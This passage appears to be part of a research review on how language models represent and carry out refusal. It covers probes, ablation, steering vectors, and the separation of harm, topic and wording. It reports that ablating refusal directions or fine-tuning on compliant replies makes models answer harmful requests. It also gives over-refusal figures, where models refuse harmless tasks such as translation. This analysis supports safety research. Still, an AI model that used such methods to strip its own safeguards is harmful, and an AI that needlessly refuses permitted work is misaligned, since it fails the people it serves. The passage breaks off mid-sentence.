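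Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. When they added any of the eleven directions to Gemma's activations, the model refused at least 92 percent of both groups. The choice of direction affected the wording of the responses more than the refusal rate. Adding the direction from questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma stress that it was not human, while adding the one from incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control when added.

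This similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because even quite different directions produce similar refusal rates once a model refuses almost everything. Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals at lower strengths, which supports their conclusion, but with some exceptions. In Llama, the direction for incomplete questions raised the refusal rate on prompts that should be refused to only 65 percent. In Qwen, the corresponding direction left the rate at about the original 50 percent, both for these prompts and for those that should be answered.

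Ablation separated the directions much more clearly. The table gives the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the model no longer refused after Joad and colleagues removed a direction:

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B (percent) | Llama-3-8B (percent) | Gemma-2-9B (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Mistaken refusals | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
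| Incomplete questions | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of all eleven categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

In Gemma, ten of the eleven single-category directions reversed fewer than 5 percent of refusals, although adding any one of them made the model refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues write that ablating the safety direction suppresses refusals on safety grounds, but the general safety direction had only a small effect on this common set of prompts. The mixed direction worked in all three models, which they interpret as a sign of a shared core. It probably worked because averaging over many kinds of request cancels what is specific to each topic.

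This may also help explain why Arditi and colleagues succeeded with two of the same models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They took their harmful instructions from four datasets and selected the direction with the best effects. A difference of means from one narrow category, without that selection, may be a much poorer guide to what the model uses.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few dictionary vectors, and found further evidence of a shared core. A small group of dictionary features was active in many kinds of refusal, and a larger group in only one or a few. Steering with the average of ten refusal features reproduced the effect in Gemma and Llama, while random features had much weaker and less regular effects.

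### Perfect classification with ten prompts

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B's refusals of two kinds of prompt, harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each kind, they fitted a linear classifier to separate those prompts from neutral questions. Both classifiers labelled every training prompt correctly, and their directions were about 75 degrees apart.

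With 10 prompts per class and activations of 3,584 coordinates, perfect separation is automatic, as Cover's count implies. Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge this and do not treat the separation as evidence. A third classifier, trained to tell the two kinds of request apart, was also perfect in cross-validation, so it did find a difference between them. But a question about a system prompt and a request for help with a weapon differ in topic as well as in how the model refuses them, so the classifier could have succeeded without detecting anything about refusal.

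Their causal test was more informative. They did not ablate the classifiers' directions. They removed 250 sparse autoencoder features associated with each kind of request:

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused (percent) | Questions about the model refused (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Linked to harmful requests | 55 | 100 |
| Linked to questions about the model | 95 | 35 |

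Removing random features changed neither rate. The selective effects suggest that the two kinds of refusal depend on partly different features, though Khindkar and Povarova tested only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind.

The drop to 35 percent mostly reflects a change of wording. Another language model, used as a judge, classified 65 percent of Gemma's original replies to questions about itself as outright refusals and 35 percent as evasions. After the ablation, it classified 40 percent as refusals and 50 percent as evasions, so Gemma disclosed little more than before.

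They also added the difference of means for harmful requests while Gemma answered questions about itself. Gemma still refused more than 80 percent of these questions, but its use of safety-related words and phrases, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length gave rates between 1.1 and 2.2. A direction from harmful requests can therefore strongly affect how a model phrases a refusal it would have given anyway, and measuring only refusal rates would not detect this effect.

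### A layer where the probe works and ablation does not

Arditi and colleagues ablated one direction throughout the network, so their result doesn't show at which layers refusal depends on it. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested this one layer at a time. Audio language models add a speech-processing component to a text model that has already had safety training. Foo and Lee converted 588 harmful prompts to speech and paired each with a benign one from the same field. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. In their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni, they computed a difference of means at several of the text model's 28 layers.

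They measured refusal by a margin between possible first tokens of the reply:

G = log Σ_{t in R} e^{z_t} − log Σ_{t in C} e^{z_t}

Here z_t is the model's score for token t, R contains refusal openings such as "I" and "Sorry", and C contains openings such as "Sure" and "Here". A positive G means the model leans towards refusal. G averaged 6.85 on harmful prompts from four categories that Foo and Lee had not used to compute the directions.

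At layers 8, 14, 16 and 20, projecting activations onto the direction separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Ablating the direction changed G by −0.10 at layer 8, −2.51 at layer 14, −7.10 at layer 16 and −5.43 at layer 20, while random directions changed it by no more than 0.02. The causal effect at layer 8 was about one-seventieth of that at layer 16, although the direction separated the prompts almost perfectly at both layers. An AUROC of 0.997 is therefore not enough to show that refusal depends on a direction at a given layer, and neither is an accuracy of 70 percent.

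The causal evidence at layer 16 is strong. After Foo and Lee ablated the direction, restoring only the removed component recovered 95 percent of the lost margin, while restoring a random component did nothing. Adding the direction to benign prompts raised their margin by 7.24. A direction computed from written prompts in the text model had 99 percent of the effect of the one computed from speech, which suggests that the audio model inherited the direction from the text model.

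However, part of the effect may come from how the prompts were worded. The harmful prompts were natural commands, while the benign ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded benign prompts, ablating it at layer 16 changed the margin by only −1.79. This was still a much larger change than at layer 8, where the margin changed by −0.03. Foo and Lee say that the templates probably also contributed to the near-perfect AUROC.

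The small effect at layer 8 doesn't prove that the model ignores the information there. Later layers may restore what the ablation removed, which is called self-repair. The request's tokens might also hold the information along other directions, and attention could then copy it back to the last token. To test for self-repair, Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, which changed the margin by −6.01. That is consistent with self-repair, but layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so the result doesn't show whether self-repair occurred.

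A change in the margin also doesn't guarantee a change in the reply:

| Model | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75 |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49 |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10 |
| DeSTA | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0 |

Subtracting the change from the original margin leaves Ultravox at about 5.4 and DeSTA at 2.2, so both would still lean towards refusal. This could explain why so few of their replies changed. Foo and Lee caution that the original margins and the changes come from separate runs, so the subtraction is only a rough guide.

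### Why adding a direction can work when removing it fails

Steering works with any vector that overlaps enough with a direction the model uses. Suppose the model uses a direction u, and a researcher has found a different direction v whose cosine with u is c. Adding v with strength α shifts the activation by αc along u. If c is 0.5, the researcher can get the full effect of u by doubling α.

Ablation can't compensate in this way, because it has no strength to turn up. If an activation has the value a along u and otherwise doesn't overlap with v, ablating v leaves

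a(1 − c²)

along u. With c at 0.5, three quarters of the signal remains. Joad and colleagues' directions, with their typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, may fit this pattern. If they share one component that controls refusal, each could induce refusal when added and yet prevent very little of it when ablated. Joad and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

To judge whether α is too large, we can compare the length of the added vector with the natural distance between the two classes' average activations. In Khindkar and Povarova's data, the average harmful and neutral activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B were 146 units apart. Joad and colleagues added a vector of 100 units at the same layer of the same model, which is not extreme by this standard. But a ratio that works at one layer may be too large at another. Khindkar and Povarova could add twice the natural distance at layer 20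 and still get coherent text, whereas adding one and a half times the distance at layer 31 made every reply degenerate.

Random directions are the usual control. They can show that an arbitrary disturbance of the same size doesn't cause refusal, but they can't rule out that a direction for danger, or for the style of the prompts, would cause it. In 3,584 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.017 with any given direction, so a random vector 100 units long shifts the activation by only about 2 units along the refusal direction. Random directions are an even weaker control for ablation. Activations usually vary much less along them than along a difference of means, so removing one deletes very little. A stricter control would use a difference of means between two groups of prompts that differ in some other obvious way but not in whether the model refuses them.

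### When ablation removes a confound

A self-published forum post from April 2026 reports that some directions can be used to detect and steer refusal but not to prevent it by ablation. The directions were computed by difference of means and by logistic regression in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. According to the post, all of them detected refusal with AUROCs of at least 0.91 and could steer it. However, its results table lists an AUROC of 0.49, which is chance level, for one direction in Mistral. In Llama 3, ablating either direction reduced refusal. In Gemma 2, ablating the logistic regression direction reduced refusal, but ablating the difference-of-means direction raised it by 3 percentage points. In Mistral, ablating the difference-of-means direction failed to reduce refusal, and ablating the logistic regression direction failed at three of the four training checkpoints.

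The author's explanation is that the difference of means can point mostly along a confound, such as how formal the prompts are. Ablation then removes the confound and leaves much of the relevant signal. The earlier network with a large idle coordinate shows how this can happen. Ablating the difference of means worked there because the activations, (10, 1) and (−10, −1), lay exactly along it. If the idle coordinate varies and one refused request has the activation (5, 1), ablation leaves about (−0.05, 0.50), and the network still refuses. An answered request at (−15, −1) also becomes about (−0.05, 0.50), so ablation makes the network refuse a request it would have answered.

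To correct for this, the author removed the strongest direction of variation within the classes before recomputing the difference of means. Ablating the new direction in Gemma 2 lowered refusal by 17 points. The post proposes a rule for deciding when to make this correction, but the author chose its cutoff on the same data, so the rule needs testing on other models. These results also don't show that logistic regression is the safer method, because the pattern reversed for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama 3. There, ablating the difference of means reduced the behaviour, while ablating the logistic regression direction had no effect.

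### A patch that switches on an unused pathway

Activation patching inserts values from a real input, but a patch along a single direction can create a combination of values the model never produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) called the result an interpretability illusion.

Suppose the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) is (1, 0, 1) for refused requests and (−1, 0, −1) for answered ones, and the network refuses if 2h₂ + h₃ is above zero. The first coordinate has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the output depends only on the third. A researcher now patches an answered request by replacing its component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from a refused request. The activation becomes (0, 1, −1), and the score is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for a normal refusal. The patch has copied information from the first coordinate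 into the second, which is zero without the patch.

A probe along this direction also classifies every request correctly, and ablation doesn't reveal the mistake either. Removing the component along the direction gives both kinds of request a score of zero, so the network can no longer distinguish them. The researcher can find the mistake by testing the coordinates separately, because deleting only the first or only the second changes nothing.

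In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitively correct explanations can count as illusions under it. They also attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is partly about what to conclude when a direction works as a whole but its parts don't work separately. The answer is clear in the three-coordinate example only because we know the whole network.

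A difference of means has some protection against this illusion because a coordinate with the same average in both classes contributes nothing to it. In the example, the difference would be (2, 0, 2), with no component along the unused coordinate. Directions that a search has optimised for their effects, like those of Wollschläger and colleagues, lack this protection. But they showed that changing a prompt's text can alter how strongly one of their independent directions appears in the activations, which is some evidence that the model uses it.

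### Several tests on one refusal direction

An independent researcher's self-published audit from August 2026 applied several of these tests to one refusal direction. The researcher expected a positive result and chose this direction to check that the audit could recognise a causal one. The harmful and harmless prompts contained the same trigger words, so a probe couldn't tell them apart by those words alone. The direction's AUROC was 0.97, compared with less than 0.6 for simple statistics of the text. The 0.97 is slightly optimistic because the researcher picked the best of five layers by the same held-out score.

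Ablating the direction cut the refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while ablating a random direction changed it by only 0.02. Adding the direction raised the rate to 0.98, which was 0.34 to 0.50 higher than with random directions, perpendicular directions and directions from the wrong layer. The result of subtracting the direction was less convincing, because it lowered the rate by 0.18 while a perpendicular direction raised it by almost as much, 0.17.

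The ablation result supports a causal role for the direction, but the model still refused about 60 percent of the requests it had originally refused. It may have refused them through another mechanism, later layers may have restored the signal, or the direction may have overlapped only partly with the one the model uses. The audit's tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

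## Harmfulness, topic and refusal as rival labels

Most of the refusal directions described so far come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. In such data, four properties usually go together. The harmful requests would help someone cause damage, they concern dangerous topics, they contain words such as "bomb" or "hack", and the model refuses them. A probe can succeed by detecting any one of these. Researchers can find out which one it learned with prompts on which the properties come apart. The table gives the score that a pure detector of each property should assign:

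| Test prompts | Harm | Topic | Wording | Coming refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model accepts | High | High | High | Low |
| Harmless question with alarming words that the model refuses, such as how to "strangle" options (a financial trade) | Low | Low | High | High |
| Harmless request on a dangerous topic that the model answers | Low | High | High | Low |
| Harmful request in unusual words that the model refuses | High | High | Low | High |

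### Harmful requests that models accept

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the first two kinds of prompt to separate harm from refusal in three chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token, directly before the reply. Both positions are at or after the end of the request, so both can hold information about all of it. But leaving out the template tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96 to 59 percent in Llama 3, from 100 to 85 percent in Llama 2 and from 98 to 81 percent in Qwen2.

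At each position and layer, they averaged the activations of harmful requests the model had refused and of harmless requests it had accepted. They then scored other requests by

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

where h is the request's activation and each μ is an average. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. The two averages differ in both harm and refusal, so they can't show which of the two the score measures. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

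In all three models, accepted harmful requests were on average closer to the harmful group at the last instruction token, and refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless group. At the last template token, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.

These are averages, and individual requests were harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues averaged the score at the last instruction token over all layers and called a request harmful if the result was positive. They report the following accuracies on the mismatched cases:

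| Model | Accepted harmful requests classified correctly (percent) | Refused harmless requests classified correctly (percent) | Average (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9 | 100.0 | 97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3 | 78.5 | 69 |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6 | 91.6 | 73 |

A classifier that only detected whether the model was about to refuse would get every one of these cases wrong. An accuracy of around 70 percent is therefore much better evidence that the classifier detects harmfulness here than it would be on ordinary data, where a refusal detector would be almost perfect. However, the classifier missed 45 percent of the harmful requests that Qwen2 accepted and 41 percent of those that Llama 3 accepted, so the clean separation in Llama 2 is not typical of the three models.

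Shared style may also partly explain why the refused harmless questions were close to the harmless reference group. The refused questions came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that contain alarming words, and so did some of the accepted questions in the reference group. But style alone would not explain why the same prompts switch groups a few tokens later.

Another way to separate harm from refusal is to change the model's behaviour and keep the prompts the same. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful instructions with compliant replies. The models began to accept new harmful instructions, but the harmfulness score of those instructions hardly changed, so the score doesn't simply follow refusal. A detector of alarming words would also have given the same scores before and after, so this experiment can't separate harm from wording.

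In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 chat models with the base models they were trained from. Harmfulness was already decodable in the base models, and further training did not systematically improve the probes. In all 18 pairs, though, it changed how strongly the MLP layers pushed the model towards refusal openings on harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. The last quarter of the network contributed a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive push before this training and 64 percent after it. In six models that reason before they answer, harmfulness stayed decodable during the reasoning, but the push towards refusal remained weak until the answer began.

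### A steering test with opposite answers

Zhao and colleagues also computed a difference of means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. At the best layer, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94 percent of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100 percent. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a signal of harm may not always be enough to cause refusal.

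Both directions can cause refusals, so that experiment doesn't show what either represents. The team therefore devised a task in which more perceived harm should lead to a "yes". After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, where the normal answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer unchanged. For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 gave similar results with a differently worded question.

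Zhao and colleagues did not add the two directions at the same tokens, which weakens the comparison. They added the harmfulness direction only before the question about harm, but the refusal direction at every input token, including the template tokens. In Qwen2, the refusal direction had almost no effect when they restricted it to the instruction, although the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement at the same tokens. The opposite effects appear only when the refusal direction also acts close to the reply, where it may directly favour words like "No".

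The harmfulness direction also depends on topic. In Qwen2, the direction computed from requests involving hate, harassment or violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the directions from other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to the question about harm for every request in the category. Subtracting the direction from adult content was just as effective, but the one from political campaigning worked for only 32 percent of requests, and the average direction across all categories worked for 52 percent. Either the model represents several kinds of harm, or these directions mix harm with topic. A probe trained on one category could therefore fail on another even if it detects real harm in the first.

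### How much the words alone reveal

The simplest way to check whether a probe is detecting wording is to train a classifier on the text alone. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained such classifiers on counts of words or short letter sequences, with rare ones weighted more heavily. The training data were harmful and everyday instructions, and the test data were new harmful instructions and the harmless questions from XSTest. The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, while probes on the activations of five language models scored 0.996 to 0.999 on the same data. Text classifiers can therefore achieve most of the probes' performance without a language model, so an AUROC of 0.99 on this data is weak evidence that the model represents harm.

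A good text-only score leaves open the possibility that the activation probe uses the same words, but doesn't prove it. Words are also legitimate evidence of harm, so a model that represents harm well would use them too.

Untrained networks provide a second baseline. In an exploratory forum post, Maruyama and Pace followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 training checkpoints. For seven categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violation, they computed the difference between the mean layer 15 activations for harmful prompts and for everyday instructions. On new prompts from the same datasets, this difference already separated the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher near the start of training, when the weights were still close to random.

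A network with random weights can support such a probe because it still gives every word its own vector. Its attention spreads fairly evenly over the preceding tokens, so a late activation contains something like an average of those vectors:

h ≈ Σ_v (n_v / N) e_v and therefore w·h ≈ Σ_v (n_v / N)(w·e_v)

Here n_v is how often word v occurs, N is the number of words, and e_v is the word's vector after the network's random transformations. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the probe can give hundreds of words almost any weights and work much like a text-only classifier that counts words.

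Maruyama and Pace tested this explanation by having a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 near the start of training but was high again in the finished chat model. They also used test sets in which the harmless prompts were harmful ones with the dangerous content replaced and the sentence structure kept. The untrained network scored roughly 0.5 to 0.7 on these. Early scores rose again when the harmless prompts were also rephrased, probably because the rephrasing introduced a new confound, a difference in style between the two classes.

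The AUROC for whether statements about cities were true was much lower in the untrained network and rose gradually during training, perhaps because such statements offer fewer verbal clues than lists of crimes.

Random labels, the basis of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, would not have revealed the problem. When Maruyama and Pace shuffled the training labels 20 times, the average AUROC was 0.51. That rules out a systematic error in the procedure, but not a real correlation between the true labels and particular words.

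Early directions were also of little use for steering. Adding them to the finished chat model either made its output incoherent or failed to control refusal reliably. Directions from later in training worked better, but the comparison is not entirely fair because later training had reorganised the activations.

### Refusing to translate a sentence

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied it in Llama-3.1-8B with tasks such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas or analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" At every layer, they trained one kind of probe to identify which of five tasks the prompt contained, another to predict whether the model would refuse or answer a harmless task, and a third to distinguish over-refusals from justified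 refusals.

The task probe was 80 percent accurate at the first layer and reached 99 percent by layer 6, which is unsurprising because each task had its own instruction template. The probe for whether the model would refuse a harmless task improved more gradually and was most accurate in the middle layers.

The probe for telling justified refusals from over-refusals was highly accurate from layer 1, and Maskey and colleagues describe the two types as distinct from the early layers. But they also warn that the two groups of prompts use different words and come from different datasets, so the probe may only have detected differences in the input. It could also have relied on the task. All 48 over-refusals in their sample came from translation and sentiment analysis, whereas many justified refusals came from requests to rephrase harmful text. A probe could identify those justified refusals by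 recognising the rephrasing template, without any information about refusal.

If a probe for a complicated judgement is nearly perfect at layer 1, before the model has done much processing, simple features of the prompts probably predict the label. The gradual rise in the second probe's accuracy is more credible evidence that the model computes something relevant, though the rise alone doesn't show what it computes.

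Interventions gave better evidence that the two types of refusal differ. Ablating the usual refusal direction reduced over-refusals from 55 to 25 percent and justified refusals from 65 to 20 percent. A steering method adapted to each task eliminated over-refusals and left justified refusals at 30 percent. Maskey and colleagues used small samples and report single runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

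Maskey and colleagues also found that over-refused prompts stayed close to other prompts with the same task, and not to the refused harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found refused harmless questions closer to refused harmful requests at the last template token. Both findings can hold, because Zhao and colleagues measured only which of two averages was closer, while Maskey and colleagues' prompts also differed in task, which dominated the activations in the middle layers. A translation request can move towards refusal and still remain near other translation requests. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine of 0.41 with the ordinary refusal direction at layer 17, so the two partly overlap.

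### Two requests on the same topic

Matched pairs test whether a probe can detect harm when the topic is the same. Schwarz, an independent researcher, had language models draft pairs of requests that were similar in topic and form but asked for different actions. For example, one request might ask for help analysing malware after an attack, and the other for help deploying it. Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. The main test set, Twin-70, contains 70 pairs.

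The probes used a difference of means between 100 harmful and 100 everyday instructions. For each model, Schwarz took another 100 harmful instructions and set the cutoff at the fifth percentile of their scores, so that about 95 percent of harmful requests would be caught. The direction and the cutoff then stayed the same for every test. The last two columns follow from Schwarz's error counts and error rates:

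| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, Twin-70 | Pairs ranked correctly (of 70) | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Harmless requests blocked (of 70) | Accuracy, original cutoff (percent) | Accuracy, refitted cutoff (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 | 51 | 67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 | 50 | 67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 | 56 | 77 |
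| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 | 51 | 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 | 63 | 77 |

With the original cutoff, Llama's probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests in Twin-70 but none of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest. The harmless Twin-70 requests are about dangerous subjects, while the XSTest questions contain alarming words but are mostly about innocent subjects. The probe therefore behaved much like a topic detector, but it detected more than topic, because it scored the harmful request higher in 58 of the 70 pairs.

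The probes that scored highly on broad data were probably not detecting an upcoming refusal. Other people had modified the Llama and Qwen 7B models to remove refusal behaviour, and probes on these models still reached 0.998 and 0.999. Schwarz also entered the requests without the template tokens that Zhao and colleagues found important for refusal.

### Why ranking can survive when the cutoff fails

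Suppose a probe's score is the danger of the topic plus one point if the request itself is harmful:

score = t + y

where t is the danger of the topic, and y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Three pairs concern topics with t = 3, 6 and 9. The harmful requests score 4, 7 and 10, and their harmless partners 3, 6 and 9. Within each pair the topic cancels out, so the probe ranks all three correctly.

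On broad data, the harmless requests are on topics like cooking and score about 0, and a cutoff of 2 separates them perfectly from the harmful requests. On the matched pairs, the same cutoff flags every request, harmful or harmless, so its accuracy is 50 percent.

Moving the cutoff helps only a little. At 6.5 the probe catches the requests scoring 7 and 10, misses the one at 4, and wrongly blocks the one at 9. It gets four of six decisions right, or 67 percent, and no other cutoff does better. The AUROC is also 0.67, because it includes comparisons between different topics. These values are close to the results for Llama. A probe can therefore reliably pick the worse of two requests on one topic and still judge single requests poorly.

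Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same broad data, made a different kind of error. They blocked at most 21 percent of the harmless requests in Twin-70 but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones. Logistic regression, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.89, ranked the requests better than the difference of means did.

More varied training data may help, although Schwarz changed several things at once. Two methods used about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories and also accounted for how activations vary. They reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.97 on Twin-70 in three models. With cutoffs fixed on separate data, they caught 87 to 97 percent of the harmful requests and blocked 13 to 26 percent of the harmless ones. On three other sets of pairs, they caught 56 to 91 percent of the harmful requests.

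When Schwarz trained classifiers on activations from the matched pairs, they reached AUROCs of 0.98 or higher on unseen pairs. The distinction was therefore decodable from the activations, and the probes trained on broad data had missed much of it. But classifiers that used only the words also reached 0.95 when trained on matched pairs. In a separate test, Schwarz found no detectable gain from adding activation scores to the text-only predictions. Even carefully matched pairs contain verbal clues, so these results don't establish that the models represent harm apart from wording.

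The text-only classifiers trained on broad data fell to 0.54 and 0.57 on Twin-70, well below the activation probes' 0.70 to 0.86. This is better evidence that activations add something, because neither type of classifier could learn the clues specific to the pairs.

A language model that Schwarz used as a second judge agreed with 94 percent of the labels across all 450 pairs. But it agreed that the two requests were similar in form in only 72 percent of the pairs, so some of the differences between them may come from form rather than harm.

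### A car probe trained without cars

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows how accurate a probe can be when its training examples don't contain the concept. The experiment used linear probes trained on ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs. For each kind, the training set had 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it, and the test set had another 100 of each.

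They then looked for images that the probe classified as containing the object when they did not. They used fifty of these false positives as the "positive" examples for a second probe. A second probe for cars, for example, might be trained on pictures of empty roads. On average, the second probes identified the real objects with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes. The second probes would pass a 70 percent rule even though none of their training images contained the object.

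The two directions for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of ordinary probes' accuracy comes from correlated features such as roads and vegetation. Images generated to match the car direction also showed these features, which became much weaker after the team removed the component that the two directions shared.

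The 74 percent figure slightly overstates the problem. The first probe was trained on the real objects, and its outputs were used to select the second probe's training images. The selection could therefore have carried information about the object itself, for instance by favouring vehicles that look like cars. It also makes the two directions similar by construction.

The ordinary probes had also learned something about their concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated how small steps along the dog direction would change the network's predictions. Predictions for dog breeds rose in about 70 percent of cases, compared with close to 50 percent for most unrelated classes, which is the rate expected from a direction with no consistent effect.

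## Steering vectors and whether separable behaviours can be steered

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated whether a step along the dog probe's direction would change the network's output. Steering vectors apply the same idea to language models, with much larger steps. If models used the directions that separate classes well, the behaviours with the highest probe scores should be the easiest to steer. Experiments on dozens of behaviours only partly support this prediction. Behaviours that separate clearly along the steering vector tend to be easier to steer. But a direction that works better as a probe can steer much less well, and some directions with near-perfect probe scores have almost no effect on the output.

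### Contrastive activation addition

Much of the evidence comes from contrastive activation addition, a method that Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues developed for chat models in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), illustrates the method with a question that tests for short-sightedness by offering the model a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars right now.

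The researcher appends "(B" to the question to get an example of the short-sighted behaviour, and "(A" to get an example of its opposite. She runs the model on both texts and saves the residual stream at the answer letter in one layer. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels much of what the two texts share. She does this for hundreds of questions and averages the differences:

s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

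Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ⁺ the answer that shows the behaviour, yᵢ⁻ the other answer, and a the activation. The letter for the answer that shows the behaviour varies at random between questions, so that s doesn't simply point from "A" to "B". The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so s is a difference-of-means direction and could also serve as a probe.

To steer, the researcher adds λs to the residual stream while the model processes a new question. A multiplier λ of 1 moves the average activation for the opposite behaviour exactly onto the average for the behaviour. She then measures the change in

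m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. Raising m by 1 multiplies the odds of the short-sighted answer by about 2.7. If the model originally gave that answer a probability of 20 percent, the probability rises to 40 percent, so steering can have a clear effect without changing which answer the model prefers.

Rimsky and colleagues used this method on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. According to Braun, they found meaningful effects on multiple-choice answers and on longer replies, but several datasets had small average effects, and large multipliers made the text worse. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that the method adds the same vector however much of the behaviour the model already shows, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine the result.

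### Examples that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested the method on 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the questions came from a collection that a language model had written to test for opinions, personality traits and potentially dangerous tendencies. For each dataset, they plotted the average m at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. A steerability of 2 means raising the multiplier by 1 raises the average m by 2, and a negative value means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

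The slope, computed separately for each question, varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The questions in some datasets, including one on short-sighted choices, formed two clusters with quite different slopes, so the average slope described neither cluster well.

The answer format was part of the cause. Suppose adding a vector raises m by 1 because of the behaviour, and also favours "Yes" over "No" by 2. Then m rises by 3 when "Yes" is the answer that shows the behaviour, and falls by 1 when "No" is. If the questions are split evenly between the two, m rises by 1 on average, even though steering lowers it on half of them. Tan and colleagues found biases towards "Yes" or "No" and towards "A" or "B", even though they had balanced the answers in the training data. These biases explained much of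 the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

Steerability was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets. This suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour, or on how the questions test for it, than on the model. The vectors usually still worked when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, though less well on average. They worked somewhat better if the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions, which is a drawback when the aim is to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

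### Agreement and separation as predictors

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the activations that predict whether steering will work. They used 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 pairs of answers to compute each vector and 500 new questions to test it. At a multiplier of 1, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all questions, and on 3 to 50 percent of them in individual datasets.

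A probe along the same direction can't detect these failures. It gives an activation h the score s·h, and after steering the score is

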